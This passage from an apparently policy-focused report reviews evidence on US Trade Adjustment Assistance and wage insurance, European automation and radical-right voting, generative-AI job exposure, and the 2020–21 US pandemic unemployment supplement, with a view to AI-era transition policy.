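There is a little evidence of how people in work saw this assistance. In 1980 Congress's auditors reported that many staff in local employment offices, who were supposed to arrange training for recipients, saw no reason to give them priority. The Office of Technology Assessment lists this among the likely reasons why so few recipients got training. The staff seem to have objected to the priority, which is different from thinking the recipients were lazy. They were also legally required to serve other clients, including poor jobseekers, so their view may not match that of taxpayers who never met a claimant.

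### Burial insurance, boondoggle and Nixon's alternative

By 1973 Meany, who had called the aid indispensable, was calling it "burial insurance". Very few union members had received anything, and imports were rising. The phrase caught on because it expressed a wider objection that the aid paid workers a little to accept losing jobs the government could have protected. People who still have jobs have good reason to agree, because a tariff might save their job, while aid helps only after they lose it.

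Conservatives and business groups called the programme a waste of public money. Unlike the unions, they objected partly to who received the aid. Some thought it paid people whom trade had not really harmed, while others saw it as a first step towards a larger welfare state for all workers. Such criticism continued for decades after the 1981 cuts. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Muhlhausen and Sherk, 2014), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged Congress to let an "ineffective and wasteful" programme expire.

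President Richard Nixon argued in *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Trade Reform Legislation* (1973) that the economy could adapt only if "all workers believe they are getting a fair break". He proposed national minimum standards for the unemployment benefits that states pay, whatever had caused the job loss. Workers hit by imports would have received benefits at the new level immediately and kept their access to retraining and help with moving. Once the standards took effect, workers who had lost their jobs for other reasons would have received the same income support.

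Congress expanded the separate programme for workers hurt by imports instead of improving benefits for everyone. Aid for these workers was attached to trade bills that presidents badly wanted, while better general benefits were not part of any such bargain. The Congressional Research Service (2013) concluded that moving ahead on trade without this aid had been difficult since 1962.

Reagan also proposed replacing the programme with one that was open to all displaced workers and had about twice the combined funding of the two existing schemes. Ruth would have lost some of her benefits under that plan. Equal treatment can mean raising Dana's benefits or cutting Ruth's, and a union asked to give up a special programme cannot be sure which will happen.

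### Whether the aid helped the people who got it

Studies of workers who received Trade Adjustment Assistance in the 1970s and 1980s generally found that they later earned no more than similar workers on ordinary unemployment benefits, though recipients who took training were more likely to find work than those who did not.

The best-known evaluation, which the research firm Mathematica carried out for the Labor Department in 2012, matched people who used the programme with people on ordinary unemployment benefits who had similar recorded characteristics. Participants earned less at first because they were in training. After four years their earnings had almost caught up, but they had not recovered the income they had lost. Including the cost of the services, Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

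The figure excludes any benefit from making freer trade politically possible, which was much of the reason for the programme. The workers lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Many of those who trained finished in the middle of the Great Recession, which hurt their results, while those who had gone straight back to work had found jobs in a better market. The two groups could also have differed in ways the records did not capture. For example, people who signed up for two years of training may already have found that nobody would hire them.

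Hyman got around this last problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to different investigators. Supervisors assigned petitions more or less at random, so workers who drew a lenient investigator should have been similar to those who drew a strict one. Suppose one investigator approves 70% of workers and another approves 50%, and the first investigator's workers go on to earn an average of $10,000 more. If the investigators affected earnings only through their decisions, the extra 20 approvals per 100 workers must account for the whole difference, or $50,000 for each extra worker approved.

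Using records of about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia, Hyman estimates that Trade Adjustment Assistance raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained. About a third of the later gain came from higher wages and the rest from being in work more. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year, mainly in states with short training courses, which may mean that the skills went out of date. The estimated annual return on the money spent is between 0% and 9.1%, though Hyman regards this as a lower bound because many approved workers never used the programme.

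This evidence is stronger than Mathematica's, but it shows only what approval did for workers with borderline petitions, because strong and hopeless petitions were decided the same way whoever reviewed them. The records also leave out Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, where many of the applicants lived.

The most favourable results concern wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Approved workers aged 50 or over could skip training and receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers who lost their jobs shortly before and shortly after turning 50, who should be nearly identical except that only the older ones qualified. Because disability insurance also becomes easier to get at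 50, the study subtracts the effect of turning 50 among workers with rejected petitions, who could not get wage insurance.

Among the 76,500 workers in the study, those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. This advantage disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more than workers just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630 over the same period. The extra taxes and the savings on other benefits exceeded the cost of the payments.

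Wage insurance might do less well on a larger scale. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would get a top-up. Smaller trials in Canada and Germany produced weak or unclear results, partly because few people took part. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) uses records from Virginia and finds that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects.

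Wage insurance should be easier to defend to taxpayers than a long unemployment benefit, because everyone who gets it is working. It could still cause resentment in the new workplace. The insurance worker from the start of this report turned down a $41,000 call-centre job after earning $68,000. She would have been too young for the American scheme, but one with no age limit or cap would have paid her half of the $27,000 gap. If she had accepted the job, she would have received $54,500 before tax, while a colleague doing the same work earned $41,000. The researchers did not ask recipients' colleagues what they thought.

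### Whether it softened the backlash

Yotam Margalit used Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions to study George W. Bush's re-election in 2004. According to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), the data covered 22,287 petitions on behalf of about 2.1 million workers between 1996 and 2004, matched with votes in 3,111 counties. In *Costly jobs* (2011), Margalit reports that Bush lost more support where people had lost jobs to foreign competition than where similar numbers had lost them for other reasons. Bush lost less support where officials had approved aid for more of the affected workers.

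Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Margalit's estimate that trade-related job losses reduced Bush's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points nationally, though by more than 4 points in the hardest-hit counties. About 122 million people voted, so 0.2 points is roughly 245,000 votes, or about one for every nine workers in the petitions. Displaced workers and their families could have produced a national effect of that size even if no one still in work changed their vote. The shift in places exposed to Chinese imports, by contrast, was too large for displaced workers to explain.

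Companies and unions can also petition the government for extra duties on competing imports. Kim and Pelc, in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (2021), found fewer such requests in counties with a history of successful aid petitions, after allowing for how hard imports had hit each county. Rejected aid petitions had no such effect. The pattern also holds within the steel industry, which requests protection especially often. These requests show what organised groups want, but a union may ask for fewer duties without its members feeling any better about trade.

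Leibenluft reports that Ritchie and You (2021) found a lower vote for Donald Trump in 2016, in both the Republican primary and the general election, in counties where officials had approved a larger share of petitions. The effects were statistically significant but modest.

The findings of all three studies agree, which is some reason to believe that aid reduced the backlash a little. The main doubt is whether approval itself caused the difference. Counties with strong unions, for example, may file better petitions and may also have been less enthusiastic about Trump to begin with. Margalit checked whether officials had rejected more petitions in Democratic counties and found that this did not explain the result, but other differences could remain. A better test would compare places that drew lenient and strict investigators, as Hyman did for earnings.

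None of the three studies measures resentment of the people who received aid. A vote against the president is closer to an expression of anger at those held responsible, and a request for tariffs may reflect fear as much as blame. County figures also combine displaced workers with their neighbours, so they cannot show whether people still in work felt reassured by the aid, disliked it or never noticed it. Most years had so few recipients that many people probably never met one.

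### Leibenluft's lessons for AI

Leibenluft concludes that future programmes should match the scale of the job losses, pay quickly, and give workers more say over what help they get. Officials spent too much effort screening out ineligible workers, and the approval process delayed aid for the rest. One remedy would be to make anyone who loses a job in a high-risk occupation eligible automatically, whatever caused the layoff.

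Automatic eligibility is attractive for AI because its effects on jobs are harder to trace. An investigator could at least compare a shirt factory's sales with import figures, but nobody keeps comparable records of the work that AI has taken from an insurance office. However, automatic eligibility would also pay some people who lost their jobs for other reasons, and it would still exclude people whose occupations were not on the list. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to technology with a similar list of occupations. Dana might well qualify under that plan, but a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt would not.

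Leibenluft proposes raising benefits for all displaced workers and adding a smaller supplement for people whom AI hits unusually hard. Otherwise, an analyst who lost a high salary to AI could receive far more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for some other reason, which Leibenluft calls perverse. The proposal is close to Nixon's plan, and it deals with the neighbour problem better than any list could. But it costs more, and in 1974 Congress chose to help a smaller group whose support it needed for a trade bill.

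## European workers who kept their jobs as automation spread

The studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance relied on county results, which mix displaced workers with their neighbours. Several European surveys record each respondent's own job and party preference, so researchers can look at people still in work separately. Most of this research concerns routine work, which consists largely of repeatable tasks that follow explicit rules. Machine operators and many bookkeepers and office clerks do such work. Earlier automation replaced these tasks most easily because programmers could write down the rules.

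### How routine jobs shrank without mass layoffs

Routine work has become less common in every European country with figures going back to the 1990s or early 2000s. Kurer (2019), in *Routine Workers in an Increasingly Automated World of Work*, tracked routine workers using a Swiss survey that interviews the same households every year. The table shows where 4,798 routine workers were at their last interview, on average a little under five years after their first.

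| Position at the last interview | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in routine work | 3,343 | 69.7% |
| Professional, managerial or technical work | 494 | 10.3% |
| Lower-paid manual or service work | 342 | 7.1% |
| Unemployed | 83 | 1.7% |
| Retired | 536 | 11.2% |

Unemployment was barely more common among people who had started in routine work than among those who had started in lower-paid manual and service jobs (1.6%). Routine work shrank mainly because people retired and too few young people took their place. Movement between jobs added to the decline, since 836 people left routine work for other jobs and 549 moved into it.

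The table probably understates the disruption, because a clerk who lost one job and found a similar one between interviews counts as having stayed. But evidence from Sweden is similar. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) estimates that workers whose occupations shrank lost on average no more than 2 to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013.

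Factory closures caused by Chinese imports left many people without work, while the decline of routine work mostly left people in jobs that fewer and fewer others wanted or could get. Many of these workers knew their jobs were in decline. In a 2018 survey of Swiss voters, respondents put the chance that a machine or software would take over their job within ten years at 24.5% on average. Routine workers gave the highest estimates, followed closely by people in lower-paid manual and service jobs. More than half of routine workers thought that new technology reduced their chances in the job market.

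### Following the same voters over time

A single survey can show that routine workers vote differently from other people, but not whether their jobs affect how they vote. People who become machine operators may have held conservative views since school. A panel survey follows the same people over several years, so researchers can see whether a person's politics change when their job does.

Kurer (2017), in an early version of *The Declining Middle*, followed routine workers using panels from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Some stayed in routine work, some moved up, some moved down and some lost their jobs. These groups differed from the start, because younger and better-educated workers found it easier to leave. Kurer adjusted for this by weighting. If 80% of older clerks and 50% of younger ones stay, each older clerk who stays counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 people, and each younger one as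 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. After weighting, those who stayed have the same mix of ages as the whole group, and doing the same for those who left makes the two groups comparable in age. The method can balance only characteristics recorded in the survey, so an unrecorded trait such as ambition could still distort the comparison.

Workers who stayed in routine jobs were drawn to conservative and right-wing populist parties. Their support faded once they left those jobs, whether they moved to something better or worse. Kurer (2020) concludes in *The Declining Middle* that these voters were reacting to a sense of relative decline rather than to poverty.

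The finding is more secure for people who stayed or moved up than for people who became unemployed. The Swiss panel contained only 83 routine workers who were unemployed at their last interview, and quite large changes in voting can go undetected in a group that small. Displaced workers may also stop voting altogether, which would reduce support for every party, including the populist right.

Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may be an ineffective remedy for right-wing populism. This is plausible, because unemployment benefits go to people who lose their jobs, and most of these voters never did. This is not a reason to withhold benefits from people who need them, but governments should not expect those benefits to calm everyone else.

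### Status threat and last-place aversion

Status threat is the usual explanation for why people who kept their jobs reacted to automation. Abou-Chadi (2025), in *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties*, describes social status as people's sense of their value based on their position in society. Occupation, education, gender and race contribute to it, as well as income. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that in many European countries and the United States, men without a degree rate their own standing much lower than such men did in the early 1990s. On this account, a bookkeeper can keep the same job and salary and still lose status, because employers no longer compete for bookkeepers and bookkeepers' children train for other work.

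Relative income can fall even when pay rises. If a clerk's pay rises by 1% a year while most other people's rises by 3%, the clerk gets richer but falls in the income ranking. The study *Who is left behind?* finds that this loss of position, rather than a fall in income, drives votes for the radical right.

Gidron and Hall argue that people who feel they are losing status draw a sharper line between respectable people like themselves and those below them. Unemployed people are an obvious group to place below that line. Placing them there would turn anger about automation, which nobody can easily punish, into resentment of people on benefits.

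Ilyana Kuziemko and three co-authors tested a related idea, last-place aversion, in experiments they published in 2014. They gave each player a different sum of money, with a dollar between one rank and the next, and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then received two more dollars and had to give them to the person either one rank above or one rank below. A player who only wanted to help the poorer person would always give downwards, but a player second from the bottom who did so would drop into last place. Players in that position were the least likely to give downwards. In a separate game, players in last place took gambles that might lift them out of it, while players in other ranks turned the same gambles down. The researchers also found that Americans who earned just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it.

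Chance decided each player's rank, so nobody could blame the poorest player for being poor, and the experiment could isolate a motive that surveys cannot. But the reluctance to give to poorer players was strongest near the bottom, and routine workers are in the middle of the pay scale, above cleaners, care workers and waiters. Last-place aversion therefore probably explains low-paid workers' attitudes towards benefits better than a bank clerk's. Status threat also applies to the clerk, but it is a vaguer idea and harder to disprove.

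### Cutting benefits for people who refuse lower-paid jobs

Im and Komp-Leukkunen (2021), in *Automation and Public Support for Workfare*, looked for this reaction in attitudes to workfare. Routine workers have a selfish reason to oppose workfare, since they might one day be subject to it. They might support it anyway if they care more about their standing than about that risk.

The researchers used the 2016 round of the European Social Survey, in which a random quarter of respondents answered questions about workfare. They kept only employees, which left 4,228 people in 22 countries. Respondents chose what should happen to unemployed people who turn down a lower-paid job:

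1. They keep all of their benefit.
2. They lose a small part.
3. They lose half.
4. They lose all of it.

The average answer was 2.36, so the typical employee wanted to cut between a small part and half of the benefit. The insurance worker who refused the $41,000 call-centre job would have lost some of her benefit in most of these countries if employees had set the rules.

The researchers then gave each respondent's occupation a score for how routine its tasks are, from −3.46 for the least routine to 1.14 for the most. Each extra point on this scale raised the answer by 0.06, after allowing for age, sex, past unemployment, health, family, ethnicity, where people lived and which country they lived in. The gap between the least and the most routine jobs is therefore

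0.06 × (1.14 − (−3.46)) = 0.06 × 4.60 ≈ 0.28

A gap of 0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 people in the most routine jobs chose the next harsher answer. It is about the same as the gap between people in country villages and big cities (0.26), and much smaller than the gap between the average answers in Israel (1.85) and Italy (3.11). It also compares two extremes. For two workers whose jobs differ by a typical amount, one standard deviation on the scale, the gap is only about 0.04.

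#### Where unemployment rose and where it fell

High unemployment makes it easier to believe that people are out of work through bad luck, so one might expect support for sanctions to soften when jobs are scarce. Im and Komp-Leukkunen expected the opposite among routine workers, because a worsening economy should increase their fear of decline. They let the effect of routine work vary with the average yearly change in each country's unemployment rate between 2006 and 2016. The estimated gap between the most and least routine jobs became

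gap = (0.06 + 0.10 × yearly change in the unemployment rate) × 4.60

A positive gap means people in the most routine jobs wanted harsher cuts than people in the least routine ones. The table compares the gaps in the article with those this formula gives.

| Country | Yearly change in unemployment rate | Gap reported | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +1.13 points | +0.52 | +0.80 |
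| Italy | +0.50 points | +0.26 | +0.51 |
| Germany | −0.62 points | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Poland | −0.78 points | −0.36 | −0.08 |

The article reports that routine workers were harsher than other employees in Spain and Italy but more lenient in Poland and Germany. The formula supports only the first finding. Each reported gap is about 0.28 lower than the one the formula gives. Because 0.28 is the gap in a country where unemployment did not change, the researchers may have left that part out of their calculation. If so, routine workers were clearly harsher in Spain and Italy but hardly different from other employees in Germany and Poland.

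A rise in unemployment went with harsher views among routine workers. The pattern held without Spain, the most extreme case. The current level of unemployment, unlike its recent change, had no significant effect. This fits the idea that people react to decline rather than to hardship itself, though 22 countries is a small sample for such a comparison.

#### What the result can bear

Im and Komp-Leukkunen had no measure of how people felt about their status. They inferred status threat from routine workers' support for a rule that could hurt them. One simpler explanation is that a machine operator on modest pay may think a lower-paid job is good enough because it resembles the operator's own. That is a judgement about control and reciprocity, two of the criteria for deservingness, and it does not require anxiety about rank.

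Education is another possible explanation, because people with less schooling tend to do more routine work. When the researchers added education to their model, the effect of routine work fell from 0.06 to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the two factors are too closely related to separate. If they are right, it remains unclear whether the job or the schooling matters.

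The outcome also rests on a single question about people who refuse work, so it is not evidence that routine workers want lower benefits for unemployed people who accept the jobs they are offered. For AI transition policy, the result is more a warning about how people still in work may react to visible refusals than evidence of hostility to aid in general.

### Risk within the household

If people react to the risk of losing their job, they may also react to the same risk for someone they live with. Abou-Chadi and Kurer (2021), in *Economic Risk within the Household and Voting for the Radical Right*, tested this with 31,312 working-age survey respondents who lived with a partner in 11 Western European countries. They measured the risk to each respondent and each partner by the unemployment rate in that person's broad occupational group. The average rate was 15.2% in elementary occupations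 such as cleaning, about 10% among machine operators, craft workers and service workers, and 6.8% among clerks.

The predicted chance of voting for the radical right rose from about 6% for people in occupations with almost no unemployment to over 17% for people in occupations where a fifth of workers were unemployed. Over the same range, a partner's unemployment risk raised the chance from 6% to about 15% when the respondent's own risk stayed the same. Abou-Chadi's later essay gives 15% for a person's own risk too. The smaller difference in risk between clerks and elementary workers multiplies the odds of a radical-right vote by about 1.7.

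Neither being unemployed nor having an unemployed partner made a significant difference to the vote, but both estimates are imprecise and do not rule out a moderate effect.

Abou-Chadi and Kurer expected either that couples would pool their risks, so that one partner's secure job makes up for the other's insecure one, or that the risk of the more endangered partner would determine how both vote. The results support the second pattern. Among people whose own risk was close to zero, those with a high-risk partner were more than twice as likely to vote for the radical right as those with a low-risk partner. A person's own risk mattered more for men than for women.

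Abou-Chadi sums this up by writing that one person at high risk "creates two radical-right voters". That is too strong, because even at the highest levels of risk most people voted for other parties. Couples in which the partners faced very different risks also made up only about 12% of the sample. And people often marry within their own class, so a partner's job may partly reflect a shared background. The same pattern appears among people in the same occupational class, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

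Support for benefits seems to work differently from voting. Earlier research, including work by Kurer, found that couples pool their risks when they think about social policy, so one partner's safe job reduces both partners' demand for protection. The insurance worker's partner, who still has a job, might therefore see little need for more generous benefits but still vote in anger about what happened to her. A government that looked only at opinion on benefits would miss that anger.

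Automation is only one of many causes of occupational unemployment. Clerks do some of the most routine work but had below-average unemployment. This study is therefore evidence about insecurity in general, and the case that automation produces the same reaction depends on other research.

### Robots and the radical-right vote

In a 2021 article on industrial robots, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig examined voting in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They saw a problem with measuring people's exposure to robots by their current job. If a welder lost that job to a robot and became a van driver, the data would show a driver whom robots do not threaten.

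The researchers estimated which job each person would probably have had before robots spread, based on characteristics such as age, sex and education and on the region's earlier mix of jobs. They combined this with how easily machines could do that job and how fast the country was installing robots. People more exposed by this measure were more likely to support the radical right. The relationship held when the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, status threat and traditional values.

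This method covers both welders who lost their jobs and those who kept them, so it is better for measuring the total effect of robots but worse for showing whether the votes came from people who lost work or from their former colleagues. Kurer's panels can separate the two groups, but they provide less evidence on whether machines were the cause. The two kinds of study support each other, but no single study follows individuals, measures the technology that threatens them and also records what they think of people on benefits.

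### Evidence that risk raises demand for redistribution

Other researchers have found that the threat of automation makes people want more help from the state. Thewissen and Rueda, using more than 64,000 survey responses, found that people in routine jobs were more in favour of redistribution, even after allowing for many other risks. They treat redistribution as insurance, which people want more of when they are more likely to need it. Owen (2020), using international surveys from 1995 to 2016, also found that workers in routine jobs favoured redistribution, and that they tended to vote for either the left or the populist right.

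Im and Komp-Leukkunen found a weak tendency in the same direction in their own sample, where routine workers leaned slightly towards both redistribution and sanctions. A worker can consistently want the government to tax the rich, protect wages and pay decent benefits, and also think that someone who refuses a job should lose part of their benefits. Survey questions about "redistribution" mostly measure what people want from the state or the rich, while questions about refusing jobs measure what they think of claimants.

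Studies find that the populist right gains from workers' insecurity more consistently than left-wing parties do, which is surprising if insecure workers want more redistribution. Abou-Chadi argues that these voters want to restore a social order in which they had a secure place, and that left-wing parties mainly offer them policies. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests more on the failure of economic explanations than on direct evidence of voters' motives.

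The people who most need help may hardly appear in this research. Haeusermann (2019) points out in *Dualization and electoral realignment* that unemployment and insecure contracts are most common among service workers, who mainly respond by not voting. The votes for right-wing populists came from skilled and routine manufacturing workers, who had long had the most secure jobs. Politicians who follow votes would therefore respond much more to people afraid of losing a good position than to people who never had one.

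*Labour market policies and support for populist radical right parties* warns that measures of automation risk produce odd results when they put every worker in an automatable job into one category. One earlier study, for instance, found these workers more likely to vote for the populist right where public services were more extensive. Some people in such jobs benefit from new technology, and an average hides the difference between them and those who don't.

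### From clerks and machine operators to professionals

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of British workers, finds that exposure to generative AI rises with the skill a job requires, the opposite of the pattern in earlier automation. Research managers, IT professionals and media professionals rank near the top, and warehouse, process plant and construction workers near the bottom. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers European workplaces, likewise finds the highest exposure in better-paid professional work such as software engineering. Exposure means that AI could do or speed up many of a job's tasks, which is not the same as losing the job.

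Im and Komp-Leukkunen's results give some reason to doubt that professionals would react as machine operators did. The link between routine tasks and support for sanctions was strong in high-technology manufacturing, where each point on the scale raised the answer by 0.31. In knowledge-intensive services, which include finance, education and IT, the corresponding figure was 0.02, which is close to zero. But the scale measures exposure to the older kind of automation, so we can't infer from a software developer's low score in 2016 how that developer feels now that AI writes code.

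Knotz's *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* provides more direct evidence from a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 27 countries. About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was likely to replace them in their job within five years. Among respondents who felt safe, graduates had about 37% lower odds of supporting the populist right than non-graduates. Among those who felt replaceable, graduates' odds were only about 20% lower.

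Feeling replaceable raised a graduate's odds of supporting the populist right by about a fifth, which would turn a 10% chance into roughly 12%. It had no measurable effect on non-graduates, which is surprising given what the studies of routine workers found. Social policy preferences accounted for only a small part of the shift among graduates. Knotz suspects that threat makes people more authoritarian, but the survey had no questions that could test this.

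The interviews ended in November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the graduates' answers reflect older technology and general unease. People who are already angry about politics may also be quicker to say that a machine will replace them. A more recent study, *What is Work For?* (2026), finds by contrast that British workers over 41 who valued the community side of their work and feared that AI would replace them leaned further left on economic questions. The effect is modest and the group narrow, but the finding suggests that anxious professionals do not always turn right.

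Professionals differ from routine workers in ways that could make them more or less resentful. Their occupations still carry high status, so they have more to lose, and many studied for years to enter them. But they also have more savings and better chances of finding other work, and before any AI shock they were less likely than non-graduates to vote for the populist right. If they feel threatened, they have the education and contacts to make themselves heard, whether they demand generous benefits, limits on AI or protection for their own professions.

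The early job figures for AI resemble the decline of routine work in that employers in the United States and France have mostly cut back on hiring young people and have dismissed few existing staff. If that continues, many workers will be like the Swiss clerks, who keep their jobs while fewer new people are hired. They will have nothing to claim from a programme for displaced workers, and some may resent paying for it.

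Young people who do not get hired may react differently. In *Disappointed Expectations*, Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) developed the term "status discordance" to study German voters whose careers fell short of their hopes. It means the difference between the status people expected when growing up and the status they reach as adults. A graduate who trained for a profession and ends up in a call centre has lost no job and may never have been poor, but would score high on that measure. Many of the graduate's new colleagues would have expected nothing better, and might have little sympathy for a special payment to someone who did.

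## The US unemployment supplement of 2020 and 2021

Trade Adjustment Assistance gave some unemployed people more than others. In the spring of 2020, Congress instead added the same weekly sum to the benefits of almost everyone out of work, regardless of why they had lost their jobs. This created a different unfairness, between unemployed people and those still working.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus closed shops, restaurants and schools, Congress passed the CARES Act. It added $600 a week to state unemployment benefits until the end of July, let people claim for longer, and opened the system to self-employed and gig workers, who normally get nothing. Claims rose from 2 million in February 2020 to 30 million in May and June, when the benefits cost almost $120 billion a month, according to *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues,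 2022).

### Why everyone got the same $600

US states run their own unemployment insurance, which typically replaces about half of the lost wage. A top-up calculated for each person could have raised that to the full wage, so that someone who had earned $500 a week would get $500 and someone who had earned $900 would get $900.

Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) explains that state computers could not calculate a different payment for each worker. More than half of the states still relied on mainframes running COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Even a flat increase of $25 in 2009 had forced many states to set up separate payment systems. RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) adds that states already worked out each claimant's average wage, so topping benefits up to, say, 85% of that wage was possible in principle.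 But state offices were already falling behind on new claims and did not have the capacity to rewrite their software.

Congress chose a flat sum, based largely on what unemployed people had earned on average before the pandemic. Most people who lost jobs in 2020 had worked in restaurants, shops and hotels and had earned less than that average, so a supplement that roughly restored the average wage gave them more than they had lost.

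### One cashier at home and one at the till

Suppose a store lays off one of two cashiers who each earn $600 a week. The state pays her $300, and the supplement brings her total to $900, a replacement rate of 150%. Her colleague still earns $600 at the till, serving customers who may be infected.

If the state replaces half of a weekly wage *w* and the federal government adds a weekly supplement *s*, an unemployed worker receives *w*/2 + *s*. That is more than the old wage whenever *w* is less than 2*s*, so the $600 supplement paid anyone who had earned under $1,200 a week more than their job had.

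| Old weekly wage | State benefit | Total with $600 supplement | Replacement rate | Total with $300 supplement | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $800 | 200% | $500 | 125% |
| $600 | $300 | $900 | 150% | $600 | 100% |
| $900 | $450 | $1,050 | 117% | $750 | 83% |
| $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 | 100% | $900 | 75% |

States also cap weekly benefits, so many better-paid people got less than the lower rows show. The insurance worker who had earned $68,000 a year would have received at most $1,254 a week, about 96% of her old pay, while the call-centre job she refused paid $788 a week.

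Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra, economists at the University of Chicago, applied each state's rules to data on workers' earnings. In May 2020, they first estimated that more than two-thirds of eligible workers could get more from benefits than from their old jobs. They later raised that share to 76%, with a median replacement rate of 145%. Among the lowest-paid fifth, the typical rate was above 200%. These figures describe what people were entitled to, but many waited weeks for the money. By the end of April 2020, states had paid fewer than half of the claims filed that year.

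Ganong gave a starker example than the cashier in Michigan Public's *For Many, $600 Jobless Benefit Makes It Hard To Return To Work* (2020). A janitor at a closed school got 50% more from benefits than from working, while a janitor at a hospital took on more risk, probably for no extra pay.

### A failed cap, no hazard pay and a smaller supplement

Before the bill passed, four Republican senators, Ben Sasse, Rick Scott, Tim Scott and Lindsey Graham, proposed capping benefits at 100% of a person's previous pay, as The Hill reported in *Senate rejects GOP attempt to change unemployment benefits in coronavirus stimulus bill*. The amendment needed 60 votes and failed 48 to 48. The vote split almost entirely along party lines, with one Democrat for the cap and two Republicans against it (Congressional Record, 2020). The Senate then passed the whole package 96 to 0, so even the critics who voted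 preferred a flawed supplement to none.

Senator Bernie Sanders answered the four Republicans by pointing out that Congress had not raised the minimum wage in ten years. He thought that if the benefit was higher than a wage of $10 or $12 an hour, the wage was too low. The Republicans wanted to close the same gap between the two cashiers by cutting the benefit.

Congress could also have closed the gap by paying cashiers and other essential workers more. In the spring of 2020 Senate Democrats proposed a bonus of up to $25,000 for each essential worker, and the Republican senator Mitt Romney proposed up to $12 an hour. In May the House of Representatives passed a relief bill with $200 billion for hazard pay, largely on party lines, but the Senate never took it up. In 2021 Congress let states and cities spend some of their federal relief money on bonuses for these workers, and some did, but there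 was never a national scheme. Employers' own "hero pay" typically added about $2 or $3 an hour, and many companies ended it within months.

The $600 supplement lapsed at the end of July 2020. President Donald Trump used disaster funds to pay $300 a week for part of the autumn, and Congress revived the supplement at $300 from January 2021. At that level, our two cashiers, one working and one unemployed, would have received the same amount.

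By the spring of 2021 employers were advertising about 8 million jobs, more than before the pandemic, but 8 million fewer people were in work. Many business owners and Republican politicians blamed the benefits for the unfilled jobs. The federal programmes were due to run until 6 September, but 26 states, all but one with a Republican governor, announced that they would leave early, most of them in June. Most also ended the extra weeks of benefits and the cover for self-employed people, so many claimants lost all their benefits, not just the $300 supplement.

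### How many people stayed away from work

Ganong and colleagues describe research that followed claimants through JPMorgan Chase bank records. The share of claimants who found a new job each week fell from about 5% before the pandemic to less than 2% in April 2020. It rose from 1.6% to 2.4% when the $600 supplement ended, and fell by about half a percentage point when the $300 supplement began. Low-paid workers, for whom the supplement was worth most, reacted more than others, which suggests that the money was at least part of the reason.

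A rise from 1.6% to 2.4% is an increase of half, so the supplement clearly mattered to some people looking for work. It had much less effect on total employment because so few people were finding new jobs anyway. The researchers estimate that without the $600, 840,000 more people would have been in work in July 2020, about one-fifteenth of the 13 million shortfall in employment since February. They estimate that without the $300, 570,000 more would have been in work in August 2021, about one-ninth of the remaining 5 million shortfall.

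More than half of the people who received the $600 supplement went back to work before it expired, and the vast majority of those jobs paid less than the benefits. About 70% of people leaving benefits that spring returned to their old employer, and anyone who refuses a recall can lose their claim. But states were struggling to check whether people had refused, so much of this return to work was in effect voluntary.

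The early withdrawals allowed a second test. Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, tracked 18,648 people who were on benefits in late April 2021 and used Earnin, an app that gives mostly low-paid workers early access to their wages. The study compared 19 states that withdrew in June with 23 that did not. By early August, for every 100 people in the sample, the withdrawal had taken about 35 off benefits and put 4.4 more into work. Across the whole sample, people lost an average of $278 a week in benefits, gained $14 in earnings and cut their spending by $145.

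Most of the gain in jobs came from people who lost their benefits completely. Among people who had lost their jobs in May, and so lost only the $300 supplement, the withdrawal made almost no difference to job finding. The effect on employment grew over time. In the published version of the study, Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2022) estimate that by early September the withdrawal had raised employment by 6.8 percentage points and reduced benefit receipt by 36.3 points.

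Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021), in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?*, reached a conclusion that sounds very different. Using the government's monthly household survey, they estimated that early withdrawal raised the flow of unemployed people into work by about two-thirds. But they also estimated that the national unemployment rate would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower in July and August if every state had withdrawn in June. That is roughly half a million people, which Ganong and colleagues consider in line with the smaller study, so the researchers disagree more about how to describe the effect than about its size.

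Senator Ted Cruz complained in July 2020 that the government was paying people "a lot more money to stay home and not work" than they had earned. He was right that most claimants received more than they had earned, but the money was the reason for staying home for only a minority. An individual employer could easily have had a different impression. In a report by the public radio network NPR that Michigan Public carried, Rachel Davis, who ran a second-hand shop in Missouri, said that one of the shop's four part-time workers had not come back, which is a serious loss for a small shop. Other workers in the same report talked mainly about the risk of infecting elderly relatives.

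### Workers who complained and what they asked for

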